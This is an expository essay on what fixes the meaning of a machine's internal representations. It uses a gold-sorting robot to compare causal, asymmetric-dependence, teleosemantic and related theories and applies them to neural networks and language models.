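# What Fixes the Meaning of a Machine's Internal Representations: What Triggers Them or What They Correspond To

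## The question and the terms it needs

A representation is an internal state of a person, animal or machine that stands for something else, and a theory of content tries to explain why it stands for that thing and not another. In the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) traces this puzzle back to Aristotle, who compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a ring without taking the gold. For most of its history the puzzle concerned minds, but learning machines now raise it too, because training leaves them with internal states that no programmer wrote and that still seem to be about things. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such a state gets its meaning from whatever triggers it, while others think the meaning comes from what the state corresponds to in the world.

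Suppose a robot sorts stones using a camera and a gripper. Training gave it an internal state, K, that switches on for some stones but not others. The training set holds 1,000 stones: 100 gold, 20 pyrite (fool's gold, a cheap yellow mineral) and 880 grey. K switches on for 95 of the gold stones and 15 of the pyrite ones. Those 110 are exactly the stones that reflect yellow light. The remaining 5 gold and 5 pyrite stones don't, perhaps because dirt covers them.

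K is a predicate, an internal symbol or state that the robot applies to some things and not others. How many errors the robot makes depends on whether K means "gold", "gold or pyrite", or "yellow reflection".

| If K means | K ought to be on for | Wrongly on | Wrongly off | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 100 stones | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| gold or pyrite | 120 stones | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| yellow reflection | 110 stones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

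The robot has the same camera, wiring and 110 activations in every row, but it has made twenty mistakes, ten or none, depending on what K means. We can always get a perfect fit by defining K's meaning as whatever switched K on, so the fact that yellow reflection fits perfectly is not a good reason to choose it. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. The engineers presumably wanted a gold detector, but whether their intention helps determine K's meaning is disputed.

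### Vehicle, content and reference

Philosophers use "vehicle" for the thing that does the representing and "content" for what it represents. K's vehicle is something in the machine, such as a voltage or a number in memory, and its content is whatever K is about.

The philosopher Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the split with an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine together cause a third. One mapping takes these states to numerals, and another takes the numerals to numbers, so that the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. Only the physical states cause anything, but without the numbers there would be no reason to describe the process as addition. Similarly, K makes the robot's gripper close, and would do so whether K meant gold or yellow light. Watching the machinery therefore doesn't immediately settle what its states represent.

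AI researchers often fail to distinguish vehicle from content. The central term in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks do what they do, is "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use the word for a part of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. An engineer could identify every transistor that makes up K in the robot and still have no view on whether K means gold.

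Reference is a narrower term than content. It is the thing, property or set of things in the world that a representation is about, and it determines whether a use of the representation is right or wrong. Two predicates can share a reference and differ in meaning. Suppose a second robot finds gold by weighing stones in water, and its predicate and K both refer to gold. Then both predicates correctly apply to the same stones. But the second robot's predicate is linked to weight and volume, while K is linked to colour, and the two robots would expect different things of a stone they had classed as gold. Some philosophers count such links as part of the meaning, and call that part sense. Others treat them only as the means by which the system picks out the reference.

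The possibility of being right or wrong distinguishes representations from natural signs, which have a simpler kind of meaning that can't be wrong. Spots on the face mean measles, and expanding metal means that the temperature is rising. Feser (2010) explains how the philosopher Fred Dretske separated such signs from representations. A natural sign indicates whatever causes it. When a faulty doorbell rings with nobody at the door, the ring accurately indicates the fault. To say that the ring was wrong, one has to hold that it is supposed to mean a visitor even when something else causes it. The same goes for K and the 15 pyrite stones.

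Martínez lists the possibility of error among several constraints that theorists widely accept. A person who sees a white wall under a hidden red bulb and takes it for a red wall has misrepresented it. A theory on which the person's state means "red, or white under red light" can't explain this mistake, because it counts the state as correct. A theory should also let a state be about things at a distance (K should be able to represent stones, and not only the pattern on the camera's sensor) and about things that don't exist, such as tree spirits. Representation also runs in one direction, so if K represents gold, it doesn't follow that gold represents K.

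Egan argues that a state can be in error if and only if it has definite content. A state with content has a satisfaction condition, the condition under which it represents accurately. If nothing settles K's satisfaction condition, nothing settles whether K met it on a given occasion, and the 15 pyrite cases are neither mistakes nor successes.

### Two meanings of "correspondence"

It sounds like common sense that K means what it does because it corresponds to something in the world. That phrase covers two ideas.

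One is about what a predicate is true of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* gives the usual definitions. An object satisfies the predicate "is F" if and only if it has the property that "F" expresses, and a simple sentence is true if and only if the object that its name denotes satisfies its predicate. So if the robot combines an internal label for stone 412 with K, the combination is true just when stone 412 has the property that K expresses. These definitions are fine, but they don't help with the robot because they assume that K expresses one particular property, and there are three candidates.

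The other idea is mirroring, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. If the robot also has an internal brightness scale, and stones that reflect more light always have higher values on it, then the order of the values matches the order of the stones by reflected light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction for whole truths and the facts that make them true. Correspondence as correlation implies nothing about the inner make-up of the two items, while correspondence as isomorphism requires them to have the same or a similar structure.

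A single on/off state has almost no structure that could mirror anything. The difference between on and off matches the difference between gold and everything else, but it matches any other division of the stones into two groups equally well. So anyone who wants to explain K's meaning by mirroring has to include K's neighbours, the other states that K is related to.

The two ideas also blur the contrast between triggers and correspondence. Causal theorists can accept that K corresponds to something. They might say that K is true of gold because of a causal link from gold to K. On that view the triggers fix the meaning, and the correspondence (in the sense of what K is true of) is the result. Some defenders of the correspondence theory of truth hope for this kind of causal account of what predicates apply to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Hartry Field and Michael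 Devitt on this point. The disagreement is therefore over which facts settle what K is true of, and whether a match of structure is among them.

### Symbols, vectors and training

K could so far be anything with an on and an off. Actual systems come in two broad designs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* calls classical and connectionist. In a classical system the vehicles are symbols, discrete items that combine into larger structures, and rules operate on them according to how they combine, roughly as a logician operates on formulas. K would be a symbol that the program can attach to the label for a stone. (Spelling the symbol G-O-L-D would make it easier for people to read. It would do nothing for the robot.)

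In a connectionist system, or neural network, the vehicles are patterns of activity. The network has many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a number of its own, its activation. The activations of a thousand units at one moment form a list of numbers, or vector. This vector is also a point in the activation space, which has a thousand dimensions, one for each unit. Every stone in front of the camera puts the network at some point in this space.

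K might be a single unit in this network or a direction in its activation space. With three units, for example, K could be the direction (1, 1, −1). A stone that produces activations (2, 1, 0) then scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 3 along that direction, and a stone that produces (0, 1, 2) scores −1. If K counts as on above a score of 2, it's on for the first stone and off for the second. Early work on image models suggested that individual neurons encode attributes such as redness or a vertical edge. According to Williams and colleagues, many researchers now think larger networks spread such attributes over many neurons, for instance as directions almost at right angles to one another.

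Directions are harder to delimit as vehicles than symbols are, because someone has to choose the threshold at which a direction counts as "on", and a different threshold could pick out a different set of stones. One sensible way to choose is by what the vehicle does, and Martínez notes that theorists usually distinguish vehicles by their effects on later processing. By that standard, the right threshold for K is the one at which the gripper closes, even if another number is more convenient for an outside observer.

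Training starts from roughly random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce some measure of error, so engineers don't choose the weights by hand. For the large language models behind chatbots, training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what people actually wrote next across an enormous body of text. In feedback training, developers adjust the model further using ratings or rewards, to favour answers that a rater or an automatic check approves of. A model that learns from text alone never receives camera images of stones at either stage, so it's harder to say how its counterpart of K would relate to gold.

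### Two uses of the word "representation"

Machine-learning researchers usually use the word "representation" in an engineering sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes this use, in which any way a model encodes its data internally counts as a representation if the model can do something with it. In this sense, the network's thousand activations represent the stone. An encoding can be better or worse for a task. For example, it may keep the information the task needs and discard the rest, or arrange the information so that a simple rule can read it off. But being good or bad for a task doesn't make an encoding true or false. The philosophical use also requires a representation to be a state that can be right or wrong about something.

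Some uses of the word fall between these two. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) order its uses by how much they require. The most permissive use counts any state that carries information about something as representing it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter use requires that the information bear on the system's goals or come in a format the system could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use it. K meets all of these requirements if the gripper depends on it. A state that tracked yellow light just as well but had no effect on anything would meet only the weaker ones.

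The permissive use leaves two gaps, which Baker and colleagues illustrate. First, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will initially reach left for an object on the right. Yet their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anybody's, so we can't call those states wrong on the basis of information alone. Second, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and on the permissive use it plausibly represents all of them at once. K likewise correlates with gold, pyrite and yellow light, so it plausibly represents all three.

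Landau and Keren accept the engineering use of "represent", but they object when researchers establish something in that sense and then draw conclusions that need the philosophical sense. Williams and colleagues suspect that the two senses were never far apart, since researchers presumably choose the word on the assumption that the states really encode something the model can use. That seems fair, because few people would say that a network "represents" truth or danger if they meant only that some numbers in it vary with truth or danger.

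One might still doubt that K has a content of its own. Egan holds that causal and structural facts narrow the candidates and that the theorist's explanatory purpose selects among those that remain. An engineer explaining why the robot makes money would say that K means gold, while one debugging the camera would say it means yellow light, and on Egan's view both could be right. Martínez finds this unsatisfying because it explains only what a state represents for scientists, when the aim was to explain what it represents for the system that has it.

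There are four main proposals for what fixes K's content without help from an interpreter. Authors draw the boundaries between them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, treats teleological theories as a way of repairing causal ones.

- On a causal-informational theory, K means what causes it to switch on, or what its being on carries information about, perhaps under some further conditions.
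- On teleosemantics, K means what evolution, learning or design selected it to track or bring about.
- On a structural-correspondence theory, K means whatever holds the matching position in the world when relations among the robot's internal states mirror relations among things outside.
- On a conceptual-role theory, K gets its meaning from its inferential and other relations to the rest of the robot's representations.

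## Meaning as what switches a state on

### Procedures as meanings

In the 1970s several AI researchers held that a symbol's meaning is the procedure a system uses to apply it. They called this view procedural semantics. Under it, K would mean whatever test the robot runs before K switches on. William Woods, one of its founders, recalls his reasons in Lotico's *What's in a Link*. Philosophers of language tied a term's meaning to an ability to decide when it is true, which they described as a mapping from possible worlds to true or false. Such a mapping is infinite, so a finite head can't store it case by case. The only finite thing Woods knew of that could produce the mapping was an abstract procedure, similar to a computer program. So he defined meaning by procedures for finding what a term refers to, checking facts and computing values.

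The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to people in *Procedural semantics* (1977), comparing understanding a sentence to the way a computer compiles a program (translates it into internal code) and then executes it. In an example from Fowler's *Mental models and meaning* (2015), someone who hears "Shut that door" first turns the words into a mental program, then runs it by getting up and closing the door. The philosopher Patrick Suppes says in *Procedural Semantics* that, for him, the meaning of "red" is the procedure he uses in a given context for applying the word.

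On this view, K's meaning is something like "take the camera image, compute the activations, and switch on if the score passes the threshold". The view is attractive because an engineer can read the procedure off the machine, and because the procedure classifies even stones that the robot has never seen. But we also want to know which property the procedure tests for, and Suppes concedes that nobody has a precise theory of how to get from procedures to properties. The robot that weighs stones in water runs a different procedure from the robot with the camera, and we can't tell from procedural semantics whether both are testing for gold.

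The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in *Tom Swift and his procedural grandmother* (1978) that the whole approach revives verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. If "this stone is gold" only means that the stone passes the camera test, then the 15 pyrite stones that pass are gold by definition. If the engineers later add an acid test, verificationism implies that they have given K a new meaning and that the old verdicts were never mistakes, though we'd like to say that the new test corrects them.

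Fodor also argued that a program's instructions concern the machine, not the world. Compiled code makes a processor fetch a number from memory, compare it with another number and store the result. So if we explain the meaning of a sentence about gold by translating it into code, we only replace its symbols with others, which are about memory locations if they are about anything.

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* that in a program that deals with finance, the stored data stand for people and money, but the program's terms stand for the stored data. He separates what the machine does with an expression from what the expression designates. For example, a line of the programming language LISP might set a variable A to 2 and then compute A + 1. The line designates the number three, while running it makes the machine return the numeral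 "3" and leaves A set to 2. Smith thinks a full account needs both sides, and he notes wide agreement that what the machine does with an expression doesn't uniquely determine what the expression designates.

Johnson-Laird replied to Fodor within the year, and Fodor answered with a three-page note, *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). The philosopher Daniel Dennett later took Johnson-Laird's side in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), writing that Johnson-Laird had accused Fodor of inventing straw men and had amply defended the accusation. Dennett himself complained that Fodor refuted idealised versions of AI theories on principle and took little interest in how the actual models worked.

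The complaint that Fodor attacked a straw man seems fair on verificationism, at least for Woods, whose procedures were abstract and didn't have to be tests that anyone could carry out. Fodor's other charge holds up better. Johnson-Laird himself later said, as Fowler reports, that his early theory explained language only by relating it "to itself", and in the 1980s he tied meaning to mental models whose structure matches the world.

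Part of the trouble is that "procedure" covers both how symbols act on other symbols and how symbols connect to the world. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) treats procedural semantics as the cognitive scientists' name for conceptual-role theory. That fits the first kind of procedure, but it fits the step from stone to camera less well. For that step, we need to explain how something in the world gets connected to K, and the obvious candidate is causation.

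### The probability-one rule

Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, explains why a causal account is so natural. How do scientists decide that some structure in a frog's visual cortex is a motion detector? Roughly, they notice that it fires when something moves in front of the frog. It's then tempting to think that this is all there is to being a motion detector. (Researchers often label the neurons of artificial networks on the same grounds.)

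Fred Dretske used probability to make this idea precise in 1981. On his account, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state, is one. Roche and Sober's survey in *Disjunction and Distality* includes the simplest theory of content along these lines, on which a state b has the content X if and only if Pr(X | B) = 1, where B is the proposition that b is on.

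Any threshold below a probability of one would be arbitrary, though requiring a probability of one sounds far too strict. Roche and Sober ask why anyone should choose 0.95 over 0.949. A lower threshold also lets information get lost along a chain. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, K gives yellow light a probability of 0.95, and yellow light gives gold a probability of 0.95. K might then give gold a probability of only about 0.90, so K would not carry the information about gold even though each link met the threshold.

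We can try the rule on the robot by treating its 1,000 training stones as the source of the probabilities.

| Candidate content | Share of all stones | Probability given that K is on | Probability divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 0.10 | 95/110, about 0.86 | 8.6 |
| gold or pyrite | 0.12 | 1 | 8.3 |
| yellow reflection | 0.11 | 1 | 9.1 |
| stone | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |

The probability-one rule excludes "gold", the meaning the engineers intended for K. It allows "gold or pyrite", "yellow reflection" and even "stone", since everything that switched K on was a stone. This is the disjunction problem again, and the rule makes it unavoidable, because K can never be wrong if it can only mean things that are certain to be present when it is on.

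The last column corrects for how common each thing is by showing how many times more likely each candidate becomes when K is on. This rules out "stone", which becomes no more likely, and puts gold ahead of "gold or pyrite", 8.6 to 8.3. A rule that picked the highest ratio would therefore choose gold over the disjunction, and the 15 pyrite cases could be errors.

Unfortunately, gold wins that comparison only because it triggers K more reliably. By Bayes' theorem, P(X | K)/P(X) equals P(K | X)/P(K), so the candidate most likely to trigger K gets the highest ratio. Gold triggered K 95% of the time and pyrite only 75%, because a quarter of the pyrite didn't reflect yellow light. Suppose those five pyrite stones were just dirty, and someone washes them, so K now comes on for all 20. Gold's ratio falls to about 8.3, while the ratio for pyrite alone rises from 6.8 to 8.7, level with yellow reflection.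 If we had to choose between the two minerals, the rule would now imply that the robot has a pyrite detector which goes wrong on 95 gold stones, even though nobody has altered the robot.

### Which link in the chain

Another problem is distance, which Roche and Sober call the distality problem. A gold stone reflects yellow light, the light produces a pattern on the camera's sensor, and the pattern switches K on. All three cause K. For K to represent stones, a theory has to select the stone over the light and the sensor pattern, but in the table yellow reflection does better than gold on both measures.

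This is more than an accident of the numbers. Gold affects K only by way of the light, so we can break down the chance that a gold stone triggers K. The 95% of gold stones that reflect yellow light all switch K on, and the other 5% never do:

P(K | gold) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

The chance of K when the stone is gold is an average of the chance of K with yellow light and the chance without it. An average can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the chance with yellow light. So gold can't trigger K more reliably than yellow light does, and by the same argument, yellow light can't trigger K more reliably than the sensor pattern does. Philosophers say that the nearer cause "screens off" the farther one, meaning that once we know whether the light is yellow, learning that the stone is gold doesn't change the chance of K.

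If we instead rank candidates by their probability given K and ignore how common they are, gold never ranks above "gold or pyrite", because a stone can't be more likely to be gold than to be gold or pyrite. A rule that helps with one problem thus tends to do badly on the other. Roche and Sober checked eight purely probabilistic rules and 240 combinations of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and others the distance problem, but none could handle both.

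Their tests were also easy to pass, since a rule only had to give the right answer in one possible case with one possible set of probabilities. The failure is therefore fairly strong evidence that correlations between K and the world, however carefully we measure them, don't fix what K means. It isn't evidence against causal theories that add something to the correlations, as Dretske's and Fodor's both do.

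### Dretske's learning period

Dretske added a learning period and required the probability to be one only during it. During this period, K switches on only for gold, so it comes to mean gold. K keeps this meaning afterwards, so a pyrite stone that triggers it causes an error.

The robot's actual training doesn't qualify, since 15 pyrite stones switched K on. Suppose instead that the engineers had left out the pyrite and trained the robot on the other 980 stones. K comes on for 95 of them, all gold, so P(gold | K) = 95/95 = 1. The robot later goes to work in a mine, finds its first piece of pyrite and grabs it. This looks like the sort of mistake Dretske wanted to allow for.

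But K would have come on for pyrite during training if anyone had shown the robot some. If the probabilities reflect what the robot would do, the probability of gold given K was already below one during training. If they reflect only the stones it saw, K's meaning depends on what was in the box, and the probability of yellow reflection given K is still 95/95. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation, and the example suggests this is right.

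Another common worry is that learning in people and animals has no definite end, so there is no moment at which errors become possible. This is less of a problem for machines, because engineers often stop training at a definite step and freeze the weights. But a network learns by producing wrong outputs and having its weights adjusted, so there may be no period of training in which K comes on only for gold. We might say that K means what training was pushing it to detect, whether or not it learned to do so. That would be a theory about what training selected K for, and Dretske himself later moved in this direction.

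### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a causal account of meaning that didn't rely on a history of learning or selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates his proposal to 1987, with a refined version in 1990. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* states the condition for the concept DOG. Dogs cause people to think DOG, and so do some other things, such as a fox in the distance. The fox wouldn't cause the thought unless dogs did, but dogs would still cause it even if foxes didn't. For K to mean gold on this account, gold has to switch K on, and two counterfactuals have to hold:

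- If gold didn't switch K on, pyrite wouldn't either.
- If pyrite didn't switch K on, gold still would.

This account clearly improves on the ratio rule because frequencies don't affect what K means. Washing five stones can't change its meaning, and K could mean gold even in a mine where most of the stones that triggered it were pyrite.

But whether the counterfactuals are true of the robot depends on how we imagine breaking each link. If we stopped gold from triggering K by making the camera blind to yellow, pyrite would stop triggering it too, as the theory requires. If we instead retrained the robot to accept pyrite and reject gold, pyrite would still trigger K. The method also matters when we break the link from pyrite to K. Adding a sensor that detects pyrite would block only pyrite, whereas blinding the camera to yellow would block gold as well.

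We usually evaluate such counterfactuals by considering the smallest change that would make them relevant. The robot detects both minerals through a single yellow channel, so the smallest change is probably to that channel, which would break both links at once. The dependence is then symmetric, and gold has no special status. We can't rule out retraining the robot for pyrite on the grounds that K is *for* gold, because that assumes the content the theory is meant to explain.

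Asymmetric dependence still faces the distance problem, because it seems to favour "yellow reflection" as the meaning of K. Gold and pyrite both trigger K only because yellow light does, and yellow light would still trigger K if all gold turned grey. Fodor's answer was that a concept like DOG has no single nearby cause. We see, hear and smell dogs, so any particular pattern on the retina could stop triggering the thought while dogs went on causing it in other ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that what people know about dogs maintains the link between dogs and DOG, but that this knowledge is an "engineering" fact about us and not part of what DOG means.

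I find it hard to see what K could gain from this answer while the robot has only one route to gold.

A robot that also weighed stones and tested them with acid would have several ways to detect the metal, so Fodor's account would be more likely to imply that its internal state means the metal rather than the light.

For Fodor, the meaning of a concept is just its reference, a view that faces some older objections. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, yet John might believe that Hesperus is beautiful and not believe that Phosphorus is. Fodor therefore has to explain why two concepts with the same content play different roles in John's thinking. He eventually replied that they differ as vehicles. By the same reasoning, the gold predicates of the camera robot and the weighing robot could have one content in two vehicles, but then content no longer explains why the two robots treat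 a stone differently. Fodor accepted this, and argued that such cases are rare enough for psychology to treat them as exceptions.

Another objection comes from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where what people call water looks and behaves like ours but is a different chemical, XYZ. A person on Earth and a physical duplicate on Twin Earth would be thinking about different substances, yet it seems odd that a psychological theory should have to treat them differently. In 1987 Fodor gave the duplicates a shared "narrow" content, a function that yields water in one setting and XYZ in the other. By 1994 he had dropped narrow content, arguing that, as far as anyone knows, chemistry doesn't allow a substance like XYZ. This reply doesn't help with K, because pyrite is real and the robot's camera can't tell it from gold.

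Putnam also criticised the theory directly in *A Theory of Reference*, from his Gifford Lectures. He argued that the ordinary notion of a cause already depends on what people find relevant. K would never switch on without a lamp, for example, but we say the gold caused it and treat the lamp as background. If our interests decide which causes count, the theory hasn't explained meaning in purely physical terms.

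Even if we settle which causes count, some candidates for a state's meaning always occur together. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan points out that whatever causal relation holds between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached parts of cows. The same is true of gold and the surface of a piece of gold, and no counterfactual about ordinary stones will separate the two.

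Fodor offered asymmetric dependence only as a sufficient condition for meaning, so a state that fails to meet it may still have content for some other reason. The trouble with K therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it does leave open what K means, if anything.

### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett doubts that there has to be an answer to what a state really means. He gives the example of a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state called Q and releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it in Q, and we call that a mistake. The owner then sells the machine to a firm in Panama, which wants it to accept quarter-balboa coins, and these trigger Q equally well. Now a quarter-balboa triggers Q correctly and an American quarter triggers it by mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

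Neither causal theory explains this. A single slug brings the probability of a quarter given Q below one, so the probability-one rule gives Q a content like "disc of this size and weight", which makes Q correct even when a slug triggers it. Asymmetric dependence doesn't explain the difference either, because quarters and balboas both trigger Q through their size and weight, and a change that stopped one from triggering it would normally stop the other. The owners' use of the machine does explain the difference. Smith takes a similar view of computers in general. He thinks a calculator, unlike a car, is a computer because people treat its parts as symbols.

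Someone who thinks that Q has a content of its own should be able to say when that content changed. It could have been when the firm signed the contract, when the ship docked, or when the first balboa went in. Any of these answers would do for practical purposes, but none seems to be something we would discover about Q. If the machine had fallen overboard and washed up on an empty beach, it's hard to see what would make Q a correct response to one disc and a mistaken response to another. So Dennett seems to be right that, for the vending machine, there is no content beyond use.

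Dennett thinks people are in the same position as the vending machine, because content depends on function and function is never perfectly determinate. If everything about how a frog works and what benefits it favours giving it one belief, he denies that the frog could really believe something else. Fodor disagrees. He thinks there is a further fact about what a mental state means, so the vending machine shows at most that artefacts get their meanings from us.

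K is a harder case than Q. If the owners sold the robot to a firm that wanted pyrite, K's 15 pyrite activations would become successes and its 95 gold activations mistakes, just as in Panama. But while an engineer designed the coin slot, training produced K by changing the weights when the robot got stones wrong. What the new owners want can't change that history. Whether K still means gold after the sale depends on whether such a history can determine what K means.

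## Meaning as what a state was selected to track

### Functions and failures

Teleosemanticists think that a history of selection can settle what K means. Martínez calls teleosemantics by far the most popular approach to mental representation. It borrows an idea from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, which is useful to doctors, but the heart is for pumping. The usual explanation goes as follows:

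1. In the past, some animals had hearts that pumped better than others.
2. Better pumping helped those animals to survive and breed.
3. Their offspring inherited the better hearts, so pumping is part of the reason hearts exist today.
4. Pumping is therefore the function of today's hearts, including the ones that can't pump.

Step 2 rules out thumping, because the noise never helped an animal to breed. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) quotes an influential definition of this kind of function by the philosopher Karen Neander. Roughly, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Some versions count only recent selection, so under them flight isn't a function of a penguin's flippers, although selection once favoured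 its ancestors' forelimbs for flying.

Step 4 makes error possible. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. Similarly, a state with the function of carrying information about something can fail to carry it, and that failure is a misrepresentation. Unlike on the simplest causal theories, a mistaken trigger doesn't become part of the state's meaning, because it doesn't help explain why the state exists.

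Many philosophers extend the idea to K because training a network resembles natural selection closely enough. Suppose the engineers used acid to find out which of the 1,000 stones were gold. The training program then strengthened the connections that led to correct grasps and weakened those that led to wrong ones. The connections that make up K survived because they helped the robot pick out gold. K's function is therefore to track gold, and the robot made twenty mistakes. Selling the robot to a firm that wants pyrite doesn't change this, at least until the firm retrains it.

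But the answer depends on where the feedback came from. Suppose the labels were supplied instead by a dealer who had never heard of pyrite and marked all 120 gold and pyrite stones as gold. The engineers still wanted a gold detector, but the training program now rewarded the robot for grabbing pyrite too. K's function would then seem to be tracking gold or pyrite, or perhaps whatever the dealer took for gold.

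### Fly, food or speck

A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its view, and a state in its visual system triggers the snap. When this response evolved, those things were mostly flies, and flies are food. The state therefore has at least three possible meanings: "small dark moving thing," "fly," and "food." What counts as a mistake depends on which is correct.

| If the state means | A fly | Another edible insect | A dark pellet |
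|---|---|---|---|
| fly | correct | mistake | mistake |
| food | correct | correct | mistake |
| small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct |

Ruth Millikan, who gave the first full version of teleosemantics in 1984, would choose "food". In her account, a representation has a producer that makes it, here the frog's visual system, and a consumer that uses it, here the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. The content is what the state had to match in the world on the past occasions when the consumer helped frogs survive and breed. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food in front of it. This also helps with the distance problem, since light reflected from a fly does not feed a frog.

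In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau applies the same reasoning to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The leopard call makes the monkeys run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

One objection is that a successful snap takes oxygen as well as food. A defender of Millikan can reply that the state doesn't represent oxygen, because oxygen is there whether or not the state is on. Infected flies and crows waiting to eat the frog are harder cases. Neander argued that Millikan's account gives the state an absurdly specific content, something like "food that isn't infected, with no crow around". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system can't have the function of signalling all that, because nothing reaching the frog's eye carries the information. This reply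 sounds right, but it makes the content depend partly on what the producer can detect.

In another case, the philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that comes on when they see something red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's account the state therefore seems to mean that there are no predators here, although it's natural to say that the kimu see red.

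Neander bases a state's meaning on its producer. Selection shaped the frog's visual system to respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state represents. On this account, the kimu's state means red. The account fits the way neuroscientists usually label cells, but it implies that a frog snapping at a pellet has perceived it accurately and was merely unlucky in the result. It also has trouble avoiding the conclusion that K means "yellow reflection", in which case the robot never made a mistake.

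Dretske had already found this problem in some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets misrepresented where the mud was, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the history of selection, which favoured the magnets because they led bacteria to the mud by following the field.

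To solve this, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If the list of possible cues is open-ended, the state can't just mean that one of them is present. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The requirement would in any case rule out determinate content for innate perceptual states, and K wouldn't qualify while the robot has only a camera.

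Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory draws on more kinds of history. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists the three processes that Shea thinks can give a behaviour a function: evolution by natural selection, a contribution to the survival of an individual, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. Frogs' habit of snapping at specks lasted because the specks were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were small and black. Shea's approach therefore rules out "speck", but it doesn't obviously decide between "fly" and "food" for frogs that never ate anything but flies.

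The third process is the important one for K. It gives the robot a standard of success even though the robot has no ancestors, and that standard depends on which grasps the training program rewarded.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate, called Swampman, would walk and talk like the original. But on a strict version of teleosemantics, its apparent thoughts aren't about anything, because content depends on history and neither evolution nor learning shaped Swampman. Many people find this hard to believe.

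Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, uses a medical example to make it easier to accept that the thoughts of a duplicate formed by chance would have no content. Suppose a man is having a heart attack when an exact duplicate of him appears in a swamp. The man's heart is failing to do what selection favoured hearts for doing. The muscle in the duplicate's chest has no such history, so it's unclear by what standard it is failing. Teleosemanticists apply the same reasoning to thoughts. A state has content only if there is a standard by which it can be correct or incorrect, and something that has just appeared by chance isn't subject to any such standard.

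They disagree about how long the duplicate would stay in this condition. Millikan and Neander thought that learning couldn't help, because real learning builds on perceptual abilities that got their functions from evolution. Swampman could only appear to learn, or "replica-learn", in Neander's phrase. Shea thinks that its states would begin to acquire content once it had interacted with its surroundings and feedback had stabilised some of its behaviour. Landau and Keren point out that this makes Shea's version much more promising for AI, since language models didn't evolve either.

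On Lalor's account, Swampman's states acquire meaning even sooner. Suppose Swampman appears with its hand already moving to wave away a fly. If there is no fly, Swampman soon stops, as the man it duplicates would, but if there is one, its eyes follow the fly and it keeps waving. Lalor thinks that its states are about the fly by then, because the match between them and the fly explains why they persist.

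Shea's answer seems better to us than either extreme. A single wave that continues because a fly is there shows that the duplicate is sensitive to flies, which the causal theories could already explain. It doesn't show that anything in the duplicate exists because it worked before. Shea can't say exactly when content begins, but this is less of a problem than it was for the vending machine in Panama, because learning is gradual.

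Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine a similar case for language models, in which an untrained model's random weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained one. The two models would respond in the same way to every prompt, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained one has states about the world. Even a brief period of further training would start to give the other such states.

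To discover what a model's states mean, we would therefore have to know how the model got its weights as well as what they are. The coincidence will never happen, so this matters little for engineers who know how a model was trained. Ordinary copying isn't a problem either, since a copied file has its weights because of the original's training, much as a child's heart exists because of what its ancestors' hearts did.

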